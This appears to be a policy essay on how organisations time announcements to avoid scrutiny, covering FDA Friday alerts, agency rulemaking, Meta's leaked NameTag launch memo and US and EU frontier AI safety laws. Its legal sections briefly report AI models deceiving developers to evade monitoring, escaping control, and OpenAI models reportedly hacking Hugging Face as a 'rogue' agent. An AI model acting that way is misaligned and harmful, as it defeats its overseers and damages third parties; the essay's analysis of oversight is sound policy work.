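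People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media. The alerts also appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles and were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage. Diestre and colleagues estimated that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce side effects from the drug by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%.

Diestre concluded that the FDA should hold a Friday alert until the following week. Suppose a drug harms 10 people a day. A Friday alert would cut that to 8, and a Monday alert, which more doctors would hear about, would cut it to 7.2. Waiting until Monday would harm 2 more people a day for three days, or 6 in total. After that, it would spare 0.8 people a day, making up for the delay in about eight days. The argument depends on that difference lasting. If doctors who missed the Friday alert heard about it within the week, waiting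 would do more harm than good.

It is easier to accept that Friday alerts get less coverage than that they cause more deaths. The FDA didn't assign alerts to weekdays at random, so the Friday alerts may have concerned different drugs. For example, the FDA might take longer to word alerts about drugs for very sick patients, and so issue more of them on Fridays. More deaths would then follow Friday alerts even if the day had no effect. We know from the dispute over Friday earnings how much such a hidden difference can matter.

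The estimated effect on deaths is also much larger than the effect on serious complications, which is surprising because both should depend on how many people stop taking the drug. But counting reports may understate the benefit of publicity. A well-covered alert may prompt doctors to report side effects they would otherwise have ignored, making alerts on other weekdays look less effective than they were. The study gives good reason to suspect that Friday alerts do harm, but its estimate of the number of deaths is much less certain. The FDA could test this by choosing the weekday of its less urgent alerts at random.

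Companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have their alerts announced on a Friday. They may have asked for a quiet day, but companies that lobby may also be larger and argue for longer over the wording, which could push the announcement to the end of the week. Diestre and colleagues write only that the prevalence of Friday alerts "might not be random". Ordinary deadlines can also bunch a regulator's work. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that drug approvals surge at month-ends and before holidays.

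A president who signs an order before a busy news day is avoiding scrutiny. The FDA, by contrast, oversees companies, and its alerts work only if people hear them. Issuing them when fewer people are listening makes them less effective, whether the agency is doing a company a favour or just finishing work before the weekend. A public body that tested AI models and published warnings about them could make the same mistake.

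### Agency rules

David Gergen, an adviser to President Reagan, said in 1984 that he had learned in Washington to release unwelcome news at 4 pm on a Friday. Gersen and O'Connell (2009), in *Hiding in Plain Sight?*, doubted that this works for the US agencies that write regulations. An agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, often for 60 days. The final rule then takes effect at least 30 days after it comes out. Companies with millions of dollars at stake are unlikely to miss a rule because it came out on a Friday. And once reporters learn that agencies release unwelcome news on Fridays, they should watch Fridays more closely, which would defeat the purpose.

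Gersen and O'Connell argued that timing matters in a different way, by changing who responds. Following an agency and finding allies against it takes effort, especially over Christmas or when Congress is away. Suppose a new rule would harm both an oil company and a small charity. The company will pay a lawyer to work through the holiday, but the charity may decide it can't afford to. The agency has then hidden nothing, but it hears only from the company.

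This led them to expect little use of Fridays for final rules and more use of congressional recesses. They expected the clearest signs of deliberate timing when agencies withdrew proposed rules, because an agency can withdraw a proposal without warning and opponents find the decision hard to challenge in court.

Two decisions from the Christmas holidays illustrate the difference. On 31 December 2003, the US workplace safety agency cancelled proposed rules to protect staff in hospitals, prisons and homeless shelters from tuberculosis. No major newspaper reported it. On 28 December 2006, the FDA asked for comments on its finding that milk and meat from cloned animals were safe. The announcement received plenty of attention because many groups already cared about the subject.

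Gersen and O'Connell tested their ideas on decisions by 47 departments and agencies from 1983 to 2008. If agencies had ignored the day of the week, they would have released about 20% of their decisions on a Friday. "Significant" decisions are those the government labels as having large economic or other effects.

| Type of decision | Share announced on a Friday |
|---|---|
| All final rules | Just under 22% |
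| Significant final rules | 31.9% |
| All withdrawals | 29.9% |
| Significant withdrawals | 30.9% |

The first row supports their doubts about Fridays, but the second doesn't. The share of significant rules that come out on Fridays is more than 50% higher than it should be, so their point that most still come out on other days is a weak defence. In a statistical model that accounted for the political situation and the type of agency, significant rules were only about 3 percentage points more likely than others to come out on a Friday.

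Many of the other tests found no effect. Final rules were no more likely to come out on a Friday under divided government, in a presidential election year or when they affected state governments. Agencies also generally didn't use quiet periods more when their political leanings clashed with the president's, which Gersen and O'Connell treated as a rough sign of controversy.

The results for recesses were mixed. Significant final rules were about 4 points more likely than other final rules to come out while Congress was away, and so were significant withdrawals compared with other withdrawals. Gersen and O'Connell had also expected agencies to favour recesses under divided government, when Congress is more likely to object. As expected, withdrawals were about 6 points more likely to fall in a recess in those periods, although they were about 4 points less likely to fall on a Friday. Final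 rules, however, were 3 to 5 points less likely to fall in a recess under divided government. Some of the recess effect may be an end-of-year rush, since agencies issue slightly more decisions in December than in any other month and Congress is often away then.

Gersen and O'Connell had no direct measure of how controversial each rule was, so a few well-hidden decisions could go undetected among thousands of routine ones. They also had no data on how many people noticed or opposed a decision, so their idea about who drops out remains untested.

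Agencies have some freedom over when to publish a rule, even after the White House has approved it. In a sample of rules that the Cato Institute examined, the average time between approval and publication was 17 days, but at the Environmental Protection Agency it was almost 46. A former White House regulatory official called the agency's delay strategic, because it issues the most controversial rules. Its rules may also take longer to prepare for publication.

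Gersen and O'Connell suggest several ways to limit when agencies can announce decisions, including a ban on announcements on Fridays, weekends and holidays. A ban would crowd more decisions into the remaining days, so each might get less attention. A more promising idea is to require an agency that announces a decision on a quiet day to announce it again on a busier one, and to count the waiting period from the second date. Few agencies would then choose a quiet day, since they would face two rounds of attention instead of one.

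### Do the three predictions hold?

The studies support the predictions unevenly.

| Action | Mainly controversial actions? | Mainly actions that can wait? | Around foreseeable distractions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli operations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive orders | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Drug safety alerts | Not known | Not known | Before weekends |
| Final rules | Weak signs | Not known | Weak signs |
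| Withdrawn rules | Mixed | Not known | Before weekends and in recesses |

The prediction about controversy has the best support, because it holds for both the army and the presidents. The prediction about delay rests almost entirely on the Israeli operations. Drug alerts suggest that it should also be reworded to count only the harm delay does to whoever influences the date. Holding back a warning can do great harm, but mostly to patients, while the FDA or the manufacturer may find the delay convenient. Similarly, an AI developer that delays a popular feature loses sales, but if it delays a safety report, much of the harm falls on its users.

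Under divided government, presidents signed more orders before busy news days, and agencies withdrew more proposals during recesses, though fewer on Fridays. Final rules did not shift towards Fridays or recesses, possibly because their opponents have usually had months to prepare, whereas presidents can sign orders and agencies can withdraw proposals without warning. An AI developer can also launch a product without warning.

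## Is there evidence that AI developers time their launches this way?

At least one AI developer has put such a plan in writing. In a May 2025 memo, staff at Meta's Reality Labs, which makes the company's smart glasses, discussed adding face recognition to them. They planned to "launch during a dynamic political environment", when many of the groups they expected "to attack us would have their resources focused on other concerns". The New York Times revealed the memo on 13 February 2026, according to Straight Arrow News' *Why Meta is waiting for the right moment to introduce smart glasses*.

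The memo is evidence of intent, whereas most of the evidence on governments and other companies is a pattern in dates. Either can exist without the other, since a company can plan to launch while its critics are busy and then never launch, and many launches can fall on busy days without anyone planning it.

### The NameTag case

The feature, which Meta calls NameTag, would let someone wearing the glasses identify a person in view and get information about them from Meta's AI assistant. Meta tried to put face recognition in its first camera glasses in 2021 but gave up because of technical problems and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). By early 2025 it was discussing the idea again. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, reportedly wanted the feature to set the glasses apart and make the assistant more useful,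 according to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026).

Meta had good reason to expect opposition. Facebook used to recognise people in users' photos using faceprints, numerical descriptions of a face. In 2021 the company said it would delete more than a billion of them. It paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit by users in Illinois, and in 2024 it agreed to a $1.4 billion settlement with Texas, as the technology magazine WIRED recounts in *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*.

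The memo also included a plan to release NameTag first to people at a conference for the blind, and only later to the general public. Meta didn't do this in 2025. Pixel Envy's blog post *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* calls the plan cynical, but accepts that face recognition might help people with disabilities. The plan could have been both sincere and tactical, since a blind person might well want to know who has just walked into the room, and critics would find it awkward to attack a product that was helping blind people. Companies use a similar tactic when they release good news alongside a data breach.

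In May 2025 civil society groups had plenty to distract them. Wilkins, in *Meta Adding Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses*, mentions President Trump's deportation campaign and Elon Musk's project to cut the federal government. Meta's staff had expected politics to draw critics away from face recognition, but by February 2026 the same politics had made it more controversial. Civil liberties groups were fighting the immigration authorities and the FBI over their use of the technology, according to Biometric Update, and a border agent had worn Meta's glasses on a raid.

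Meta told the Times that it was "still thinking through options" and would be thoughtful before releasing anything. It added that similar products were already on the market. Its statement didn't address the remark about timing.

In March, 64 critical organisations, with the Consumer Federation of America listed first, quoted the remark in a letter to Meta and promised to oppose the feature "on all fronts". In April, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and two of its state affiliates led a second letter with 75 signatories, according to Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition*.

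The groups weren't too busy to notice, but that doesn't show that Meta misjudged them. Reporters had already done the investigating, and signing a letter takes far less work than testing a product or going to court. The March signatories included a car safety group and an affordable housing foundation, which are unlikely to do much more about smart glasses. The leak also gave the groups a better story than the feature alone would have.

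On 4 June, WIRED reported that much of NameTag was already in Meta AI, the phone app that accompanies the glasses. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Core parts of the system had been in the app since January, before the Times story, although ordinary users couldn't turn them on. If Meta activated the system, the app would make a faceprint of each face the glasses captured, compare it with a database on the phone that could receive updates from Meta, and crop and save the faces it didn't recognise.

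Two outside researchers reproduced the main findings. Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, said the feature "seems nearly ready to go". The other researcher, who uses the pseudonym Buchodi, got the system to recognise a photograph of the philosopher Michel Foucault, WIRED later reported.

Meta removed nearly all of the code the next day. According to WIRED's *Meta Deletes Face-Recognition System From Its Smart Glasses App*, Meta's head of communications, Andy Stone, had written in response to the story that the feature "does not exist", and its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had called the reporting "incredibly misleading". Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Stone then said the feature was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision.

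*Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta denied removing the code because of the story. Quintin and Alajaji (2026) of the EFF credited a public outcry in *VICTORY*. The EFF had a stake in claiming a win, but Meta's denial is hard to believe. WIRED had sent the company ten questions before publishing, so Meta knew the story was coming, and it deleted the code within a day.

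On a podcast on 8 July, Bosworth described NameTag as a way to recognise people whom the wearer had already met, and said it would be "a great feature". He also said that Meta was exploring several uses, including help for visually impaired people (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). A Meta spokesperson told WIRED that Bosworth's remarks didn't contradict Stone, because Bosworth had said "would" and consumers couldn't use the feature. The spokesperson added that Meta was not building a way to connect the glasses to a central database of the world's people.

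According to Pero (2026), in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems*, Bosworth suggested in June that public opinion would settle how much privacy people should expect around smart glasses. This has some merit, since norms about new devices take time to form. But public opinion is a much weaker check if a company launches when the groups that would inform the public are busy.

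Opposition continued in September, when two parents and their children in Illinois and California sued Meta over the unreleased software, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. On 29 October, less than a week before the midterm elections, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey opened an inquiry into Meta's glasses. They asked Meta to reply by 25 November (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). The inquiry is only loosely connected to NameTag. The senators were mainly concerned that the glasses capture sensitive images without consent and that Meta trains AI on them, according to Law360's *Meta Faces Senate Inquiry Over AI Glasses Privacy Risks*.

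### What the memo proves

The memo is good evidence that people at Meta saw their critics' distraction as an advantage and wrote this into a launch plan. It is more direct evidence than any pattern in launch dates could be. NameTag is also the kind of product whose launch a company should be most tempted to time, because it was bound to be controversial and Meta could delay it, as it was an optional feature of glasses that were already selling well.

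It is less clear that the remark determined a date. The Times, which had seen the document, reported that Meta considered the turmoil good timing for the release. That is the more natural reading of the quoted sentence, though on its own it could be a forecast that politics would be turbulent whenever Meta launched. Even if Meta saw an advantage in its critics being busy, it may not have chosen the date for that reason, and the staff who wrote the memo may not have been the people who would choose it.

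The memo also doesn't show that Meta timed a launch this way, because NameTag never reached users. Nine months passed between the memo and the leak, and American politics was turbulent throughout. If Meta had been waiting only for its opponents to be distracted, it could have launched in the summer of 2025.

Something else must have held the feature back. It may not have been ready. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* describes Meta as still testing software from Rank One Computing, a supplier to the police and the US military. The law may also have held it back, since Illinois and Texas require companies to get people's consent before capturing their faceprints, and a quiet launch gives little protection against a later lawsuit. After February 2026, the leak would have made a quiet launch almost impossible.

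The memo also doesn't show that other developers reason the same way. Meta had already agreed to pay over $2 billion in total to settle cases over faceprints and other biometric data, so it had more to fear from a backlash than most companies. On the other hand, leaks depend on luck, and a company could plan a launch around its critics without writing it down. Company lawyers have probably also learned from the NameTag story to keep such remarks out of launch plans. So if no similar memo appears in the next few years, that will be only weak evidence that the practice is rare.

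For most launches, the date is the only evidence outsiders have of why a developer chose it. For example, xAI added image editing to its chatbot Grok in late December 2025. That date doesn't show that xAI was trying to avoid scrutiny, though the holiday timing may have looked suspicious.

### Innocent reasons for a date

Developers choose launch dates for many reasons unrelated to avoiding scrutiny. Some of these would produce the same pattern as strategic timing, so any study has to account for them.

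Conferences are the easiest to check, because companies announce them in advance. Meta held its 2026 Connect conference on 23 and 24 September, as it had announced in *Save the Date*. *Meta Connect 2026* (2026) lists several new glasses that Meta announced there, including a pair without a camera, but doesn't list face recognition. If Meta had launched NameTag at Connect, six weeks before the midterm elections, readers of the memo would have taken the date as proof of strategic timing, even though Meta normally presents new glasses at Connect.

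A developer may also rush out a product because a competitor has just released one, and both launches then get less attention than they would have had alone. In a study that measured how busy AI reporters were, this would look the same as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. A developer that did want to avoid scrutiny might also launch on the day of a rival's major release, so researchers couldn't infer the motive from the date.

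Managers could push launches towards the end of March, June, September or December so that sales count towards their quarterly targets. The December deadline falls close to Christmas, when fewer people are paying attention. Companies may also finish products just before a holiday because staff want to complete their work before they leave, much as the FDA's drug approvals surge before holidays.

Finally, products often launch late. Meta put its glasses with a built-in display on sale in Canada, the UK, France and Italy eight months after pausing plans to do so. Someone who knew only the final date could not tell when the company had originally wanted to launch.

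### How to test for a pattern

Researchers could study AI launches much as economists have studied executive orders and data breaches. They would first need a list of launches compiled from developers' release notes and successive versions of their apps, because a list based on news reports would leave out launches that went unnoticed.

Researchers would then have to decide which launches were controversial. They could give reviewers a plain description of each product, without the date, the company's name or the public reaction, and ask them how much opposition they would expect. This would be better than counting complaints or critical articles, because a launch that a developer successfully hid would draw few of them and be wrongly classified as uncontroversial.

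Next, the researchers would measure news pressure on the day after each launch, leaving out stories about AI, and compare it with the same weekday in the four weeks before and the four weeks after. If nobody times launches, about half of those days should be busier than their comparison days. The comparison removes differences between weekdays and most differences between seasons. They could also check whether any pattern was stronger for optional features than for flagship models, and before predictable events than before unexpected ones.

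The launch date can be hard to determine. NameTag's code reached phones in January, and the public learned of it in June, but nobody ever turned the feature on for users. Software companies often ship inactive code for ordinary reasons, such as testing or releasing a feature to a few users at a time. But once the code is on people's phones, a company can activate it on almost any day, which makes it easy to wait for a good moment. The study should therefore use the date when the feature first became available to users.

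Television news may also be the wrong measure of distraction, because Meta's staff were counting on civil society groups being busy, and those groups can be busy on a slow news day. Researchers could instead count the lawsuits, letters and public statements these groups produce on other subjects each week.

### How many launches would it take?

If developers time only a few of their launches, the pattern will be hard to distinguish from chance. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of finding a pattern that isn't there, and want at least an 80% chance of finding one that is. The second figure is the study's power. The number of controversial launches needed is then roughly

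*n* = (1.4 / *d*)²

where *d* is the difference between one half and the true share of launches on busier days. To see where the 1.4 comes from, note that the observed share varies by chance with a standard error of 0.5/√*n*. The result has to be 1.96 standard errors away from one half to meet the 5% standard. The true share has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out to give 80% power. That makes 2.8 standard errors, and 2.8 × 0.5 is 1.4.

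The share of launches on busier days also indicates how many launches companies are moving to those days. If they deliberately place one launch in five on a busier day, and the rest split evenly between busier and quieter days, the share is 20% plus half of 80%, or 60%.

| True share on busier days | Launches deliberately placed there | Launches needed |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1 in 25 | 4,900 |
| 55% | 1 in 10 | 784 |
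| 60% | 1 in 5 | 196 |

The earlier studies suggest which row is realistic. If news pressure follows a bell curve and its effect is steady, the 4.44% rise in data breach announcements per standard deviation means that about 52% of announcements fall on busier news days. The same calculation gives about 59% for presidents' orders on disputed topics under divided government. AI developers could be anywhere in this range or outside it, and detecting a 52% share would take about 25 times as many launches as detecting a 59% share.

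If ten large developers each made 20 controversial launches a year, collecting 196 launches for a study would take about a year, and collecting 4,900 would take more than 24 years. The industry and its critics would change so much in that time that an average over the whole period would mean little.

Even these figures are optimistic. To rule out the innocent reasons, researchers would want to compare controversial launches with harmless ones. Because both shares vary by chance, they would need about 385 launches in each group to detect a difference between 60% and 50%, and about 9,800 in each to detect one between 52% and 50%. Launches also tend to come in batches. Four controversial features presented at one conference count as little more than one launch, because the developer chose a single date for all of them.

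Suppose a study of 200 controversial launches finds that exactly half fell on busier days. The margin of error would run from 43% to 57%, so AI developers could still be timing as many as one launch in seven to fall on a busier day. If the true share were 52%, a study of this size would miss the pattern about nine times out of ten.

An average across all developers can also hide one company that times its launches. If a developer responsible for one launch in 25 timed all of its launches, the overall share falling on busier days would rise only from 50% to 52%. Checking each developer separately would help, because a company that doesn't time its launches has only a 1 in 64 chance of putting six out of six on busier days. But among 25 such companies, there is about a one in three chance that at least one will do so by luck, so researchers would need to name the company they suspected before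 looking at its dates.

The kind of timing described in the Meta memo would be even harder to detect. A "dynamic political environment" can last for months or years, so comparing neighbouring weeks wouldn't show anything unusual about any date within it. Comparing whole periods wouldn't help much either, because there are so few of them. The United States has only five national election campaigns in a decade, however many products developers launch.

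For these reasons, internal documents are likely to reveal more about developers' motives than launch dates will. Journalists obtained the Meta memo through a leak, but courts can also order companies to hand over their plans. If the parents' lawsuit leads to such an order, the documents might show whether anyone at Meta acted on the memo.

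## Which AI rules depend on outsiders reacting?

Outsiders rarely find out why a developer chose a launch date, but several laws now entitle them to some information about the product. California requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish safety documents, New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union (EU) has its own rules. How far each law relies on watchdogs depends on what a developer must publish and how long before launch, who may act on the information, and what happens if nobody complains.

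### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

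Many controversial launches of optional features fall outside these limits, and these are the launches developers have most reason to time. Face recognition in smart glasses, for example, can help a stalker, but it won't kill 50 people in one incident, and adding it to a phone app doesn't create a new frontier model. SB 53 would therefore probably not have required Meta to publish anything about NameTag.

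A developer that launches a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a report "before, or concurrently with" the launch. The report can come out at the same moment as the model, so a watchdog may get no warning. It must give the model's release date, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. An ordinary safety report counts if it contains all this. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

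The same-day rule prevents late safety reports, so developers have more to gain from choosing the launch day. But they can still delay disclosing changes to their frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. The wording seems to allow a company to drop a safeguard on 1 October, launch a model without it on 2 October and tell the public on 31 October. Until then, watchdogs would be checking the launch against a promise the company had already withdrawn.

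Only California's attorney general can sue over a breach of these duties. SB 53 gives citizens information but not the standing to sue, whereas Congress gave them both in the fire-alarm system that McCubbins and Schwartz described. Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may review their reports but must review those from developers.

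The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If a week's delay costs $3 million, as with the hypothetical voice feature, a company whose safety report needs another week would save money by launching without it and paying the full fine. Bad publicity or several violations at once could make launching early cost more than waiting. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, and the publicity depends on watchdogs.

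Some information reaches officials even if nobody complains. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must also send summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use to the emergency office. Employees who manage the risk of critical incidents can take concerns to the attorney general, and the law forbids retaliation against them.

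"Critical safety incident" has a narrow meaning, however. Stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) or losing control of a model counts only if someone is hurt as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that broke into another company's network and copied its files might not qualify.

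### New York and Illinois

MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as nearly identical to California's law in definitions, duties and enforcement, except that Illinois also requires audits. Like California, New York will require frameworks, launch reports and incident reports, but it will also make developers register with the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Developers there will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, as The Paypers notes in *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

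New York's RAISE Act requires no audits and has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The state therefore depends mainly on developers to report their own problems when no outsider spots them.

Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor checks whether the developer has kept to its framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

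Launch reports are due from 2027 and must summarise assessments made under a company's framework, but companies don't have to have a framework until 2028. This gap probably matters little, because the same companies already need one in California.

Two smaller duties affect how much work watchdogs have to do. Illinois requires the summaries to be machine-readable, so an outside group could write a program that flags missing information on any day of the year. From 2027, large developers must also keep a current statement on file with the state's emergency management agency before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and is due once a year or when ownership changes, so it gives no warning of a particular launch.

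In Illinois, as in California, members of the public can report incidents but can't sue. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Each state collects its own confidential reports, so officials in one state may not know what a developer has told officials in another. Narayan (2026) suggests in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could share its reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. More officials could then see a report without relying on the press to spread it.

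### The European Union

The EU AI Act (2024) gives officials more power than the American laws do but entitles the public to less safety information. It sets duties for general-purpose models and adds more for those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Such differences can matter, since disagreements over definitions and scope have often held up legislation, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

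A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. Because the threshold is based on the computation used in training, the Commission's AI Office may hear about a model months before launch. No other duty in the four laws comes as close to giving advance warning of a launch. But the notification doesn't have to include a launch date, and it goes to officials rather than to watchdogs.

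Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give the AI Office a full safety report by the time they launch a model with systemic risk. The report can be up to 15 working days late if the developer is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The Act itself requires developers to publish a summary of the training data. Signatories publish summaries of their safety reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

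The European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Commission, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it, but it doesn't have to wait for either. This makes the EU system the only one of the four with a clear legal basis for police-patrol oversight.

These duties under the Act have applied to new models since August 2025, but they became enforceable only on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine the models' developers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million, which would give it more reason to finish its report before launching. After four months, it is too early to judge whether the AI Office will inspect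 models without being prompted.

| Law | What the public sees | Latest date | Who can penalise | If no outsider complains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, risk summaries | Launch day | Attorney general | Incident, internal-use and staff reports |
| RAISE Act | Framework, launch report | Launch day | Attorney general | Incident reports |
| SB 315 | As SB 53, plus audits from 2028 | Launch day | Attorney general | As SB 53, plus yearly audits |
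| EU rules | Training-data summary, some risk summaries | Launch day for the data summary | European Commission | Commission can inspect |

The dates in the table are for launch reports, since frameworks and audits follow their own timetables.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test in February 2026, a month after it took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk on the company's own scale. But OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* said the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level and was treating it as if it had.

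At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had launched the model without them. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so leaving out a required safeguard would break the law.

Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the dispute was about how to read the framework. OpenAI argued that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and its experts' judgment suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked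 this autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on indirect tests.

The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped the rankings for completing tasks on its own. It also said the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the launch. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous.

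OpenAI's interpretation may be right, but the company wrote the rule, interpreted it and published the interpretation along with the product. The law allows same-day publication, so nobody outside the company could challenge the interpretation before the model was in use.

SB 53 excuses inaccurate statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but it has no similar exception for failing to follow a framework. If OpenAI's framework did require the safeguards, an honest misreading would not by itself excuse the company. A developer can reduce this risk by writing a vaguer framework, which is harder to violate, so the law may discourage the precise commitments that outsiders can check most easily.

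The Midas Project detected a possible breach within about a week of the launch, and the press covered its claim. The group could do this because OpenAI had published both a promise and an account of the launch, which could be compared. After that, the group had to wait for the state to act. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No penalty or public ruling over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

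The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether the company had properly implemented its protections against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made a second allegation in September, that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including those on the danger of losing control of a model.

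By then, the state had begun to act on the hack. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September, according to his office's statement *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office alleged that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. In the suit, the state blames the hack on the lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026), and calls OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026).

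The state's first visible action thus came after a hack, about six months after a watchdog had raised a related concern. That fits Kamarck's complaint that oversight tends to follow headlines about failures. Still, Bonta's office may not have ignored the February complaint. It may have been investigating in private, or it may have found OpenAI's reading of OpenAI's framework convincing. Watchdogs can't tell what happened, so they don't know whether to gather more evidence or drop the matter.

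### The case for relying on disclosure

Defenders of these laws base their case on how little anyone knows about the risks. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They would let developers, who have much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Lawmakers could then use what they learn to write better rules.

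The argument from flexibility is similar. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a generally pro-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates the problem. A legislature trying to define dangerous autonomy in 2025 would have had to choose a test when even OpenAI lacked a reliable one. A developer can change its framework as soon as it finds a better test.

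Disclosure also places little burden on developers. The California Legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and the law lets them use their existing safety reports to comply. The main change is that they now face legal risk if they ignore their own promises. Brookings, another think tank, describes the law as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability without freezing a technology that many people consider economically important. MultiState reports that OpenAI has endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a national standard. The endorsement suggests that the company finds the burden bearable, and possibly that the laws require little.

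Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) takes the second view. This campaign group points out that a company could write a framework admitting that it does almost nothing about a risk, and could abandon any commitment by publishing a new version. The group argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

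The defenders' strongest argument is that SB 53 is a place to start. Without it, the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a promise, not the law. The Carnegie report also treats the law as a first step, and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Several contributors to the report have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome, including California's emergency office, Anthropic and OpenAI, but these criticisms don't obviously favour any of those organisations.

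SB 53 is weak on the "verify" part of "trust but verify". It has officials review incident reports and lets the attorney general sue, but it creates no inspectors and requires no audits. The state can demand documents once it has a reason to suspect something, as the subpoena to OpenAI shows, but in many cases that reason will have to come from outside the government.

### If nobody were watching

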